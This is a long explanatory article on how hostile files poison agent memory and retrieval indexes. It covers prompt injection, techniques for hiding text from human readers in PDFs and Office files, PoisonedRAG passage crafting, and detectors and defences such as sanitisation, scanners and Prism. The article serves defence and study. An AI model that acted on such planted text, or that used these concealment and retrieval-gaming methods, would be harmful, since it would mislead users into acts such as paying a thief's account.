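# Protecting agent memory and retrieved text from poisoned files

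## How agents take in files, retrieve passages and keep memories

A language model receives a question, along with any accompanying material, and writes a continuation. The model retains nothing from the exchange afterward. Developers have added retrieval and long-term memory to make these models more useful at work. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches passages from a document index and places them in the model's input, so the model can answer from documents that were not in its training data. Long-term memory stores information from one session for use in later ones. An agent is a language model that also acts through tools, for example by reading files or sending email. Its harness is the ordinary software around the model that runs the tools, assembles the input and stores the memory.

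Outsiders write much of the text that agents retrieve and remember. A firm's index holds contracts and price lists from other firms, and an assistant's notes may be based on a document that the user never finished reading. An attacker who plants false or hostile text in such a document can corrupt both the index and the notes. Security researchers call this poisoning. A poisoned passage in the index or a poisoned memory in the notes can influence what the agent does weeks later.

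Suppose a clerk in a small factory's accounts department uploads a pump supplier's twelve-page PDF of trading terms to an assistant to ask about delivery times. Somebody has tampered with the PDF by adding a false payment rule to page nine. Under this rule, the supplier's invoices are paid into a new bank account, which belongs to a thief, and amounts under €20,000 need no second approval. The clerk never reads as far as page nine because they only want to know about delivery.

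### From the PDF to the model's input

A PDF mostly records where to draw characters on a page. Before a language model can read the file as text, an extractor has to rebuild words, lines and paragraphs from those positions. The model then works from the extractor's output, which can contain text that isn't visible on the page. Suppose the false rule here is in ordinary visible text and is extracted unchanged.

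If the file is short, the harness can put all of it into the input. An archive of thousands of documents won't fit, so the harness cuts each document into passages (often called chunks) and indexes those. For example, if passages are 300 words long and overlap by 50, twelve pages of 400 words give nineteen passages. The false rule is two sentences long and falls within one of them, surrounded by genuine text about invoicing.

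An embedding model, usually much smaller than the model that writes the answers, then converts each passage into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Its training pushes texts on similar subjects towards vectors that point in similar directions. When a question comes in, the same model converts the question too, and the harness compares the two vectors, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them:

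sim(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

Here q is the question's vector and p is the passage's. The harness ranks all passages by this score and keeps the k highest, which engineers call top-k retrieval. Besides embeddings, *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists keyword matching, searches over a graph of linked facts, and mixtures of these.

A month later a colleague of the clerk asks the assistant how to pay the latest pump invoice. With k set to four, and with invented scores, the ranking might look like this:

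| Passage | Similarity to the question | In the model's input? |
|---|---|---|
| False payment rule, supplier's PDF | 0.84 | Yes |
| Genuine invoicing terms, same PDF | 0.81 | Yes |
| Last year's invoice from the supplier | 0.77 | Yes |
| Email about a late payment to the supplier | 0.74 | Yes |
| The factory's own rule on checking new bank details by phone | 0.69 | No |

The formula doesn't account for whether a passage is true or who wrote it, so a false statement about paying the supplier can score as highly as a true one. Here, the false statement has also helped crowd out the one passage that would have stopped the payment. The harness now pastes the four highest-scoring passages into the model's input, together with the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the colleague's question, and the model uses all of this text to write its answer.

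### What counts as memory

Long-term memory holds what the agent has kept for itself, while the index holds other people's documents. Lin and colleagues point out that a large context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once, is no substitute for long-term memory because its contents don't automatically carry over to the next session.

In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) define an agent's memory as a triple, M = (S, W, R). S is the store that persists between sessions. W is the write function, which takes the current context (everything in the model's input) and produces a change to the store. R is the retrieval function, which takes a query and returns some of the stored entries. While the assistant answers the question about delivery times, the supplier's PDF is part of the context, so W takes it as input. The definition does not require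 W to record which words came from the clerk and which from page nine. Dash and colleagues say that current systems have no robust mechanism for tracking where a stored entry came from.

Dash and colleagues divide long-term memory into three types, and the payment rule could end up in any of them. Factual memory holds statements about the user or the world, such as the supplier's bank details. Experience memory holds records of the agent's past tasks and their outcomes. A forged record might show that an earlier pump invoice was paid to the new account without a second approval and without any problems. Procedural memory holds reusable instructions, and a corrupted routine for paying invoices might leave out the approval step. Dash and colleagues consider procedural memory the most damaging type to corrupt because the agent loads a procedure and carries it out, whereas a fact only informs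 its reasoning. Material from a file enters memory through one of four write channels, which range from an explicit command to save something to the automatic summary of a long session.

### How developers build it

In the simplest design, the model calls a tool to add lines to an explicit list, and the harness puts the whole list into the input of every session. If the payment rule gets onto the list, it will be in the input the next morning when the clerk wants help with a holiday rota, and still be there when an invoice arrives.

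Mem0, an open-source memory library, uses a separate language-model call to extract short facts from the conversation, even if nobody asks the assistant to remember anything. The harness stores these facts and later retrieves the ones that resemble the user's current message. The extracting model would treat a new account number as a valid fact about the supplier, and the stored fact would not show which PDF it came from unless the harness recorded the source.

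Other systems skip the extraction and index the old conversations themselves, searching them as they would documents. A cruder design, the sliding window, keeps the most recent history in the input until newer text pushes it out. Das, Piet and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan Hippo*, compared attacks on these four designs (the list, Mem0, the searchable index and the sliding window) by fitting each in turn to the same simulated email assistant.

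Coding agents often keep instructions and memories in plain text files. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, begins every session by loading CLAUDE.md, where the user writes standing instructions, and MEMORY.md, an index of the notes that the agent writes for itself. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes both as context that the model tries to follow, with no guarantee that it will. Several other coding agents use AGENTS.md for the same purpose as CLAUDE.md. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, checked the loading rules against Anthropic's documentation on 12 November 2026. By default, Claude Code reads AGENTS.md only where it finds no CLAUDE.md. It loads the first 200 lines or the first 25 KB of MEMORY.md, whichever limit comes sooner, and leaves longer notes in separate topic files that it opens on demand. Soldani warns that nothing reviews these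 notes before the agent uses them.

The big consumer assistants mix these designs, and the mix keeps changing. ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of saved memories. A year later OpenAI added a background process that composes memories from past chats. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the new architecture built on that process in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, memory can now draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, connected apps such as Gmail, and files in Library, depending on the user's plan and region.

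ChatGPT automatically saves eligible uploads to Library and, where the settings allow, refers to them in later chats. According to OpenAI's *Using Library to manage files in ChatGPT*, deleting the chat does not delete the saved file. The supplier's PDF could therefore affect the clerk's answers months later, even if the assistant never wrote a memory entry about it.

Claude saves memories during the conversation as separate topics, and each project has its own memory. The topics are short files that the user can edit, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Claude searches past chats through a separate feature that uses RAG, and Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* says each search appears on screen as a tool call. Developers who build their own agents can use Anthropic's memory tool, which lets Claude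 read and write a directory of files on the developer's own infrastructure. Google's Gemini keeps an editable list of things the user has told it to remember, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. Google says another feature, Personal Intelligence, lets Gemini personalise its answers using past chats and connected apps such as Gmail and Drive.

The designs differ in what a user can inspect. Claude's settings show all saved topics, while ChatGPT shows a summary that may leave out details. Das and colleagues observe that users typically cannot see inside embedding stores, so a poisoned entry can remain in one without raising suspicion.

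### Prompt injection

So far the payment rule has only been a false statement. The thief could also add a sentence on page nine telling the assistant to save the new account number or to send the next payment there. Hiding instructions in material that the model was only meant to read is called prompt injection.

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "prompt injection" to September 2022, when Simon Willison coined it by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a form field. In the early cases, known as direct prompt injection, the attacker was the user, who tried to get a chatbot to break its rules. Indirect prompt injection, which emerged in 2023, targets the user. The attacker tampers with a web page, an email or a document, such as the clerk's PDF, and waits for the victim's assistant to read it.

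Language models cannot use the fix that protects databases. A programmer can send a database the command and the contents of a form separately, and the database will never execute the contents. A language model receives both through the same input. Dash and colleagues describe that input as one flat sequence of tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), with no structural division between instructions and data. They take this from earlier work rather than measuring it, but it follows from how harnesses assemble the input. Developers mark where the system prompt ends and the user's message begins, but those markers are tokens too. The model has learned in training to give some parts of the input more weight than others, but this is only a tendency, and a cleverly worded document can work against it. Dash and colleagues add that when text from several sources shares one input,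 the model cannot reliably tell which source a given statement came from.

Even a perfect detector of instructions would not solve the problem, because people give documents to assistants so that the assistant will act on them. A supplier's payment terms, for example, are instructions that a customer is supposed to follow. Whether the assistant should obey an instruction depends on who wrote it and with what authority, and the text alone cannot establish either. An attacker can also avoid instructions entirely. The memory attacks that Dash and colleagues describe include planting invented facts, phrased like any other business information, which the agent stores because they look relevant. A filter that searches for commands addressed to the model would not detect them.

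### What the attacker can and cannot do

In the setting that matters for ordinary users, the attacker controls only a file. The thief can choose every word of the PDF but cannot open the assistant's memory, change its system prompt, send messages in the clerk's name or observe the model as it runs. The thief learns that the scheme has worked only when money arrives.

According to Dash and colleagues, an attack on memory succeeds only if it causes the agent to write to memory, determines what the agent writes, and produces an entry that comes back in a later session and influences what the agent does. The attacker has no further chance to intervene after the entry is written. But one successful write is enough, whereas an ordinary prompt injection has to be in the input each time it is to have an effect.

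Researchers disagree about how much such an attacker knows. Dash and colleagues assume the attacker knows nothing about the model and has only the agent's public documentation. Das and colleagues assume the attacker knows the system prompt, the memory design and the list of tools, but not the model's weights. They argue that a defence that holds against a well-informed attacker will also hold against a weaker one, and that a real attacker could learn much of this by setting up a similar agent and probing it. Assuming a well-informed attacker seems right for judging defences, though it probably overstates what a casual fraudster would achieve.

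Both groups exclude malicious users and attackers who write to the memory store directly, though some well-known results come from those settings. AgentPoison, a 2024 attack, succeeded more than 80% of the time with less than 0.1% of the stored material poisoned, but it requires an attacker who can add entries to the store. An attacker without that access would first have to get the assistant to add them.

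### Two ways of persisting

Brodt and colleagues argue that prompt injection has grown into a kind of malware they call promptware, and they divide its course into seven stages, from first entry to final damage. The fourth stage is persistence, which takes two forms. In both, the planted text survives beyond a single use of the model.

With retrieval-dependent persistence, the planted text is in an outside store, such as a document index or a mailbox, and takes effect only when a search brings it up. For example, the supplier's PDF in the factory's index does nothing when people ask about holidays or spare parts, but becomes active when somebody asks about paying for pumps. With retrieval-independent persistence, the text is in a memory that the harness loads into every session, whatever the user asks.

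Brodt and colleagues list thirty-six incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026, of which nine involve the retrieval-dependent form and six the retrieval-independent form. Morris II, a self-copying attack on email assistants that researchers demonstrated in March 2024, survived in stored emails that the assistants later retrieved. In a demonstration that October, a web page planted an instruction in ChatGPT's memory to keep fetching new commands from a public site, which gave the attacker something close to remote control. The table mixes laboratory demonstrations with attacks on real products, so its counts show that such attacks are possible but provide little evidence of how often they happen.

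Brodt and colleagues write that the retrieval-independent form guarantees reactivation, but it guarantees only that the text enters the model's input, and the model may still ignore it. Some memories also depend on retrieval, as documents in an index do. Mem0 returns a stored fact only if it resembles the current message. Brodt and colleagues give ChatGPT's memory as an example of the independent form, but OpenAI says it now selects what is relevant to a response, so at least part of it depends on retrieval. Claude Code uses both forms. A false payment rule near the top of MEMORY.md enters the model's input in every session on that project, while the same rule in a topic file has no effect until the agent opens it.

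## When the text a model reads differs from the page a person sees

In the example so far, the false payment rule was in ordinary print, and the clerk would have found it by reading to page nine. A more careful thief can make the rule appear in the extractor's output but nowhere on the page. The clerk could then read all twelve pages, find nothing wrong and still give the assistant a bank account number that nobody at the factory has seen.

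A file's human view is what a person sees when they open it normally. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, set two conditions for the extracted text to match this view. Let V(D) be the set of claims that a person can see in a document D, and let X_e(D) be the set of claims in the text that extractor e produces from D. The extraction is sound if X_e(D) contains no material claim that V(D) lacks or contradicts. It is complete if X_e(D) omits nothing from V(D) whose absence would change the outcome of the task. A claim is material if it would change the answer to the user's question or the facts in a summary, so whether losing a footnote matters can depend on the question.

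The hidden payment rule breaks the first condition. The second also matters to the factory. If the factory's rule on checking new bank details by phone were in a page footer, and the extractor dropped footers, the assistant would have no reason to suggest the phone call.

### Why a PDF page has two readings

A PDF puts a letter on a page by giving a character code, a font and a position. The font contains the shape to draw for that code, so software can display the page without identifying the letter. A text extractor has to identify the letter from information elsewhere in the file. It first checks a table called ToUnicode, which pairs character codes with characters. If the file has no such table, the extractor infers the character from the name the font gives the shape. If that also fails, it treats the code itself as the character.

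The PDF standard does not require the shape on the page to match the character in the table. Liu and Ming don't call this a fault in the standard. The separate table lets people search and copy text set in unusual fonts, and the format is older than language models.

Liu and Ming looked for ways that the text extracted from a PDF can differ from the page a person sees. They had a language model search a machine-readable version of the PDF standard for ambiguous rules, then tested its suggestions on real PDF software. From 532 groups of test files, they identified 25 distinct mechanisms, which they call extraction gaps and sort into four families.

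An attacker can change the text that software extracts from a PDF without changing how the page looks. One method is to edit the ToUnicode table, which maps the codes used to draw characters to the letters they represent. The code that draws an "R" can then be extracted as an "A" throughout the document. Another method uses ActualText, an accessibility feature that attaches replacement text to part of a page. Some extractors return the replacement and ignore the words on the page. With either method, a correct account number on the page could become the attacker's account number in the model's input.

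Eleven gaps between the text a model reads and the page a person sees come from hidden text. The most familiar example is white text on a white background, but text can also be transparent, too small to see, beyond the edge of the page, behind a picture or in a layer that is switched off. One drawing mode places text on the page without displaying it. Scanning software uses this mode to put searchable text behind the picture of a page, so its presence alone doesn't prove an attack.

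Three gaps concern reading order. Each fragment of text has its own coordinates, so the file can list the fragments in any order. On one test page, a person reads six items row by row, as A B C D E F. The file lists the left column before the right, so an extractor that follows that order returns A C E B D F. On a page listing suppliers and their account numbers, the same reordering could match a number to the wrong supplier, even though every word and digit is genuine and visible.

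The last eight gaps involve font decoding. The file lacks some of the font information, and extractors compensate in different ways. One file draws "ABC" with a font whose letter shapes have misleading names, and an extractor that relies on the names returns "CAB". In another, a missing field makes some extractors read the bytes in pairs, which turns Latin letters into Chinese characters.

### The extractor matters more than the model

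Liu and Ming tested the 25 gaps on 16 PDF processing stacks, meaning extractors or longer chains of software that turn a PDF into text. Every gap caused a mismatch on at least one stack. Adobe Acrobat had the fewest mismatches, 9, partly because several of the font files made its text export fail. PDFium, the library inside Google's Chrome browser, had 22.

Liu and Ming then tested seven commercial services through their official APIs in March 2026. The documents were one page long, and the prompts asked for a short summary or for an answer from the text. A gap counted as exposed if the planted content appeared in at least one of ten calls. By that measure, the number of exposed gaps ranged from 12 for Gemini 3 to 21 for GPT-5.4. Although that threshold is low, 161 of the 169 exposed combinations of gap and service produced the planted content in at least eight of ten calls. When they removed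 the gaps and kept the visible text, the planted content never appeared in 1,260 runs.

How a file reached the model sometimes mattered more than which model read it. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 differ widely in ability, yet all three exposed the same 15 gaps. Sonnet 4.6 exposed 19 when Liu and Ming used Anthropic's web chat instead of the API. GPT-5.4 exposed 21 gaps through OpenAI's API and 17 through Microsoft's Azure cloud. Running a model on one's own computer did not avoid the problem, because the desktop programs Ollama and LM Studio use their own PDF extractors, which let through 16 and 17 gaps respectively. Liu and Ming conclude that exposure depends mainly on the ingestion software, which builds the model's input from the file. This is to be expected, because a model that receives only the extracted text has no page to compare it with.

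Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues had already shown some of this in *The Hidden Threat in Plain Text* (2025). They tried 19 ways of planting or obscuring text in Word, HTML and PDF files on five data loaders, the components that read files into a RAG index. The attacks worked in 74.4% of 357 test scenarios, and also against complete services such as Google's NotebookLM. Liu and Ming explain the causes and add 14 gaps for which they found no direct counterpart in earlier attacks on PDF ingestion.

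People already hide text in documents outside the laboratory. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 résumés from the recruiting firm hireEZ and flagged 2,030, about 1%, for hidden text meant to influence screening. Over 90% of these contained no instruction, only data such as extra skills or invented experience. Most of this hidden text is therefore closer to the false payment rule than to a command addressed to a model. In one of the study's two résumé collections, the rate was already between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, when much of this text was probably aimed at keyword searches. It rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% by late 2025.

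### Stored values and displayed values in Office files

Word, Excel and PowerPoint files are ZIP archives of linked XML files, with text in some of them and the rules for displaying it in others. Office applies those rules when a person opens the document, but most text extractors apply only some of them.

*When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) describes a budget spreadsheet whose total is stored as 1,000,000. The cell's number format, stored in a different part of the file, ends in a comma, which makes Excel divide the figure by a thousand before displaying it. A manager therefore sees $1,000 and may approve the budget on that basis. Of seven spreadsheet extractors, six ignored the format and returned 1,000,000, and only Apache Tika returned $1,000. Checking the extracted number against the file would not reveal the problem, because the cell does contain 1,000,000.

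A number format can make a spreadsheet cell that stores 1,000,000 display "1,000", and neither number is always the right one. Accountants use this format in tables headed "in thousands", where the stored million is the true amount and "1,000" would mislead without the heading. An attacker uses the same format but leaves out the heading. Li found number formats that materially change the displayed value in 7% of 917 real spreadsheets, so the format alone is not a sign of fraud.

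*Beyond the Editing Canvas* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related trick using spreadsheets, which can store a formula together with the result of its last calculation. In one example, Excel recalculates the formula when the file opens and shows 57,299, while an extractor that can't calculate returns the stored result, which the attacker has set to 92,874.

To map these differences, Li placed unique marker strings in locations where Office files can hold text, then ran ten widely used extractors on the files. In 31 of these locations, at least one extractor's output differed from what a person sees. In 19 of the 31, extractors returned content that is not visible in the default view, including hidden rows, speaker notes and text beyond the edge of a slide. In the other 12, they omitted visible content such as headers, footers and text boxes. PowerPoint extractors mostly added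 hidden text, while Word extractors mostly omitted visible text.

An extractor can do well on one of Liu and Ming's conditions by doing badly on the other. The library python-docx exposed only one of the eight Word mechanisms that Liu and colleagues tested, but in Li's tests it also dropped six kinds of visible Word content. Broader converters extract more of what a person sees, but also more of what an attacker has hidden. Microsoft's markitdown exposed 17 of Liu and colleagues' 21 mechanisms across the three formats. Success on one trick is also little evidence that an extractor will handle another. Tika handled the budget correctly but returned the concealed value in all three of Liu and colleagues' tests where formatting changed what a cell displayed.

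### Tests on assistants and coding agents

Li built five kinds of attack document, none of which contained an instruction to the model. The first hid a false claim of a security certification. The second put a pump's pressure limit of 80 psi in a footer that many extractors skip. The third used the number format. The fourth was a slide with three text boxes that read "Contractor indemnifies Client" from left to right. The boxes had tiny differences in height and were stored in reverse order in the file, so common extractors return "Client indemnifies Contractor". The fifth placed a hidden "un" before the visible word "authorized".

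In October 2026 Li gave these files to four chat assistants and four coding agents with ordinary requests, such as to summarise the file. An attack succeeded if the answer adopted the false reading without mentioning a discrepancy. These are the successes in ten trials:

| System | Hidden claim | Footer | Number format | Slide order | Hidden "un" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
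| ChatGPT | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude | 10 | 6 | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | 10 | 10 | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| OpenAI Codex | 10 | 10 | 9 | 2 | 10 |
| Claude Code | 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Google Antigravity | 0 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The attacks succeeded in 64% of the 400 trials, and every system failed all ten trials of at least one attack. Li used only a few documents for each attack, so the results measure how reliably a given trick works but are a poor guide to how often varied hostile files would succeed.

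The last four rows cover coding agents, which choose their own tools for opening a file. Copilot CLI and Codex mostly relied on standard extraction. Claude Code and Antigravity unpacked the archive and inspected its parts, so they resisted most of the attacks. In one case, Antigravity reported that a cell displayed 1,000 but stored 1,000,000, while Claude Code ignored the number format and accepted 1,000,000 every time.

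To separate the extractor's effect from the model's, Li also gave GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 markitdown's output for four of the five attacks, and then the text of a clean version of each document. All three gave the false answer in every trial with markitdown's output and the correct answer in every trial with the clean text. Opus 5.5 checked the inflated total against the individual budget lines, but those lines had the same format and were inflated too, so their sum matched the total.

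Other results support this. Liu and colleagues found that four APIs returned the planted content in 48% to 76% of trials. They also found that three Claude models of different sizes exposed the same 16 mechanisms when they received files through the same software. In Notion, a document application that lets users choose among models, Li found that all five attacks succeeded against Kimi K3 and none succeeded against Grok 4.6. However, Grok had also called a vision model to look at the rendered document, while Kimi had answered from the extracted text alone, so the gap may not reflect a difference between the models themselves.

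### Stripping markup and normalising characters

Sanitisation means removing or neutralising harmful parts of a text before a model uses or stores it. Some methods look for instructions by their meaning, while others check only the document's form, such as whether its text is visible and which characters it uses. The form-based methods that use the least computation delete hidden markup and convert unusual characters to standard ones.

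Attackers can hide instructions in characters that a model reads but a screen does not show. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes zero-width characters and an invisible set of "tags" that mirrors the ordinary alphabet. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) tests five frontier models on instructions in both encodings, and recounts how the researcher Johann Rehberger used tags to pass hidden instructions to Microsoft Copilot. Sanitisers usually strip invisible characters in the same step as they apply NFKC, a normalisation standard that replaces variants such as full-width letters with ordinary ones.

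Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, measured both methods on a collection of 6,200 pages in the style of social media. They recorded how often a RAG system followed an instruction planted in a page:

| Location of the instruction | No defence | Markup stripped | Characters normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden page elements | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% |
| Text positioned off screen | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% |
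| Image descriptions | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% |
| Accessibility labels (ARIA) | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% |

Stripping and normalisation each work on the carriers they were built for and have almost no effect on the rest. Together with a rule that every sentence of the answer must cite a retrieved passage, they reduced the average attack success rate from 24.9% to 4.7%. Stripping added about 3% to the response time and normalisation less than 0.5%, and the share of questions that the system could answer fell by about two percentage points. On a separate set of real web pages, adaptive attacks raised the success rate after stripping from 12.0% to 15.8%. The models in these tests, such as Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, are old and mostly small, so the comparison between methods is more useful today than the rates.

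About half of the attacks that still worked after all the defences were visible commands in the body of the page, which a filter for hidden text isn't designed to remove.

Normalisation can also damage a document. NFKC turns 10² into 102, and a harness that strips every zero-width character will misspell some words in Persian and Hindi. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends comparing the raw text with the normalised version and logging every character that was dropped or changed. For the factory, such a log would show that a supplier's PDF had contained several hundred invisible characters before they were removed.

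### When there is nothing hidden to remove

OpenDataLoader, a PDF extractor advertised as protecting against prompt injection, uses rules about visibility that catch only some hidden text. In the configuration that Liu and Ming tested, it removed text of almost no size, text of zero height and text in switched-off layers, but let through eight other kinds of hidden text, the altered ToUnicode table and two of the reading-order gaps. The Kimi service removed most separate hidden paragraphs, but usually missed a few hidden characters at the end of a visible code, which are enough for an attacker to change an account number.

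More rules might catch the remaining kinds of hidden text, but they would not fix the altered table, which has no extra text to remove. The extractor wrongly converts the one account number, which is fully visible on the page. A slide with its boxes in the wrong order also contains only the words a person sees, and the budget cell contains one number. Deleting any of these would remove something the user needs. A filter cannot restore a dropped footer either, since filters only remove text. In all these cases the fault is a mismatch between the page and the text, so a program that examines only one of them cannot find it.

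### Scanners and detectors

Detectors that read only the extracted text do badly even on hidden text. In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) generated 29,322 PDFs, a third of them with hidden instructions, and gave the extracted text to PromptGuard, a small classifier from Meta that looks for prompt injection. It found 25% of the hostile files. Zhang and colleagues tested real résumés and measured detection rates of only 5% for PromptGuard and 7% for PromptArmor, a detector built on a larger model. A list of skills is normal in a résumé, and extraction discards the white ink that would make it suspicious.

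Thienpreecha and Subramanian's own detector combines the extracted text with features of the PDF's structure. It found 971 of 973 hostile files in the test set and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of 4%. If only one file in a hundred is hostile, as with the résumés, that rate means about four false alarms for every hostile file found. The detector also failed on acrostics, which spell out a message in the first letters of words or lines. It ranked the hostile file above its harmless twin in only 42% of pairs, when chance would give 50%. All the files were synthetic and one page long, and nobody tried to adapt the attacks to the detector.

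A static scanner examines a file's structure without rendering its pages. Liu and Ming wrote one that takes under 0.3 seconds per PDF, while rendering the pages and reading them with optical character recognition (OCR) takes more than 20. Its rules flag all 25 of their gaps, but they wrote the rules for those same test files. On academic papers, it reported text overrides in 0.02% of files and suspicious fonts in 6.81%. The thirty font warnings they inspected were all harmless, and most were by-products of the typesetting system LaTeX. Liu and Ming recommend using the scanner to choose which files to examine more closely, and advise against blocking files on its findings alone.

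This approach works less well for Office files. Li found speaker notes in 71% of real presentations and footers in 56% of Word documents, so a scanner that flagged every feature an attacker might use would flag most of an office's files.

### Comparing the page with the text

The more direct approach is to render the page and compare it with the extracted text. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) first searches the extracted text for passages that resemble a known type of hidden prompt, such as a request for a good review. It then renders the part of the page where each passage should be and uses OCR to check whether the words are visible. This check does not depend on how somebody hid the text.

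PhantomLint found the hidden prompt in all 113 real documents that contained one. Among 3,257 papers accepted at ICML, a machine-learning conference, it raised three false alarms, a rate of about 0.09%. It took 68 seconds per paper on a laptop. The perfect score may overstate how well it detects other hidden prompts, because Murray collected many of the 113 documents by searching the web for the same sorts of phrases that the tool looks for. PhantomLint would probably miss the false payment rule, which resembles no such phrase and so would never reach the second step. It would also pass a page whose words come out in the wrong order, because its comparison checks only for missing words.

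Zhang and colleagues tested two methods that examined whole résumés without relying on a list of phrases. In the first, a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, looked for differences between the page images and the extracted text. In the second, simple rules on size, colour and visible ink picked out suspicious fragments, and a language model judged only those. The first method took 24.8 seconds and cost $0.0134 per résumé, and 92.7% of its warnings were right. The second took 1.35 seconds and cost $0.0001 per résumé, and 86.1% of its warnings were right. It also flagged more résumés. The vision model sometimes reported visible text as hidden, and files longer than about twenty pages often timed out.

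Zhang and colleagues checked 100 of the 61,151 résumés that both methods had passed and found no hidden text. With a sample that small, up to about 3% of the passed résumés, or some 1,800, could still contain hidden text. That is roughly twice the number that the two methods flagged.

### Reading only the page image

A service can avoid the comparison by giving the model images of the pages instead of extracted text. This keeps hidden text and altered tables out of the input, but it would not stop a false rule written in visible text. Sending an image of every page is also expensive. Li estimates that text extraction costs roughly a hundredth as much.

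The cost may explain what Liu and Ming observed in Gemini's web chat. None of the 25 gaps worked there on a one-page document, although 12 worked through the API. When they added harmless pages in front of the attack, none worked at 40 or 80 pages either, but 21 worked at 120 pages, including every override and every kind of hidden text. The service had apparently switched from page images to extracted text, and it showed the user no notice of the change. A company that tested only short files would have wrongly concluded that the service was also safe for long contracts.

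### Rebuilding the human view

Li's own defence, Prism, works out what a person would see in an Office file from the rules of the file format, usually without drawing anything. For a file f, its output is

C(f) = serialize(order(display(visible(atoms(f)))))

Prism first collects the pieces of text and the cell values (atoms). It then removes those that the default view hides (visible), applies the number formats (display), puts the pieces in order and joins them. Prism therefore removes the hidden "un" and shows the 1,000,000 in cell B9 as $1,000. It keeps the footer with the pressure limit because it collects text from footers as well as from the body.

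Prism takes about 0.5 milliseconds per document, compared with 63 for markitdown. Li tested it on 28 further attack files that used the same kinds of trick with different wording, values and hiding places. Prism extracted the right text from all 28, and markitdown from none. Li also gave each version of the text to three language models. All 84 answers based on markitdown's text were wrong, and none of those based on Prism's were. When used to check another extractor's output, Prism flagged 5 of 193 harmless files, several of which did contain text that a person could not see.

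The file format gives no reading order for the boxes on a slide, and different programs may put a floating text box in different places. Li describes a Word sentence, "the contract is valid", with a floating box that contains the word "not". Whether a person reads the contract as valid can depend on which program opens the file. For such cases, Prism draws the document with two separate programs and has a vision model read both pictures. If the two readings agree, Prism uses their order. Otherwise, it reports the passage as ambiguous. Prism recovered the order on all 14 slide layouts that had one clear reading order, eight of which were attacks. Nearly all presentations and about a fifth of Word documents need this step, which takes about 12 seconds.

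The same author produced the attack files and the defence, so the perfect scores mainly show that Prism applies the format's rules correctly. They don't show how well it would resist someone trying to evade it. Li found that text half a point high gets past the fast step, and has not yet tested whether the slower step would catch it. The fast step also does not yet cover text in charts or the content of slides.

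Strictly following the human view also leaves out some useful text. Speaker notes and image descriptions are outside the default view, but someone who asks for a summary of a talk may well want the notes. An extractor could keep such text and mark where it came from, so that the harness could treat a speaker note or an old calculation result differently from the text on the page. Liu and colleagues observe that ingestion software rarely records this.

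## How a planted passage gets retrieved and changes an answer

After extraction, the false payment rule is in the factory's index along with the rest of the supplier's PDF. To change an answer, it must rank above thousands of other passages to be included in the model's input, and then influence the answer more than any accurate passages there. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) states these as two conditions that a poisoned passage must meet.

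### The retrieval and generation conditions

Let E(Q) be the k passages that the retriever returns for a question Q, and let R be the answer the attacker wants. A planted passage P meets the retrieval condition if P ∈ E(Q). It meets the generation condition if the model answers R when P is the only passage it receives:

LLM(Q, {P}) = R

A planted passage must be retrieved and must also lead the model to the attacker's chosen answer, and these two conditions can conflict. A copy of the question matches the question almost perfectly but contains no false answer. Zou and colleagues therefore built each passage from two parts. The first was the question itself, so that the retriever would select the passage. The second was about thirty words of false information written by GPT-4, which they regenerated until a model that read it gave the chosen answer. This took about two queries on average.

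They planted five such passages for each of 100 questions in a collection of 2.68 million Wikipedia passages (the Natural Questions benchmark, or NQ), and the retriever returned five passages per question. They also tried each part alone:

| Planted text | Share of planted passages retrieved | Share of questions with the wanted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 100% | 3% |
| False text only | 48% | 69% |
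| Both | 96% | 97% |

On HotpotQA, another Wikipedia benchmark, the false text alone succeeded every time. A paragraph of ordinary prose on the right subject can therefore be enough, which matters because an attacker can't know the exact wording of the question. Even on NQ, success fell only from 97% to 87% when Zou and colleagues reworded the questions after planting the passages.

The retriever returned a planted passage for only 0.3% of 1,000 unrelated questions, and none of the answers changed. A company that tested its assistant with routine questions would probably not notice the planted passages.

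### How k and the number of planted passages matter

A small example, with vectors of only two numbers, shows how k affects which honest passages the false rule crowds out. Suppose the question about paying the pump invoice has the vector (4, 3) and the false rule has (12, 5). Their cosine similarity is

(4 × 12 + 3 × 5) / (5 × 13) = 63/65 ≈ 0.97

If the genuine invoicing terms have the vector (3, 4), they score 0.96. The factory's rule on checking new bank details by phone, at (1, 0), scores 0.80. Before the tampering, with k = 2, the model would have received the terms and the phone rule. Now it receives the false rule and the terms. Setting k to 3 brings the phone rule back, but a second planted passage with a similar score would push it out again. If N planted passages outrank the genuine ones, only k − N places remain for genuine text, and none if N is at least k.

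Zou and colleagues measured what happens after retrieval by fixing the number of planted passages among the five that the model read. These are the results on NQ:

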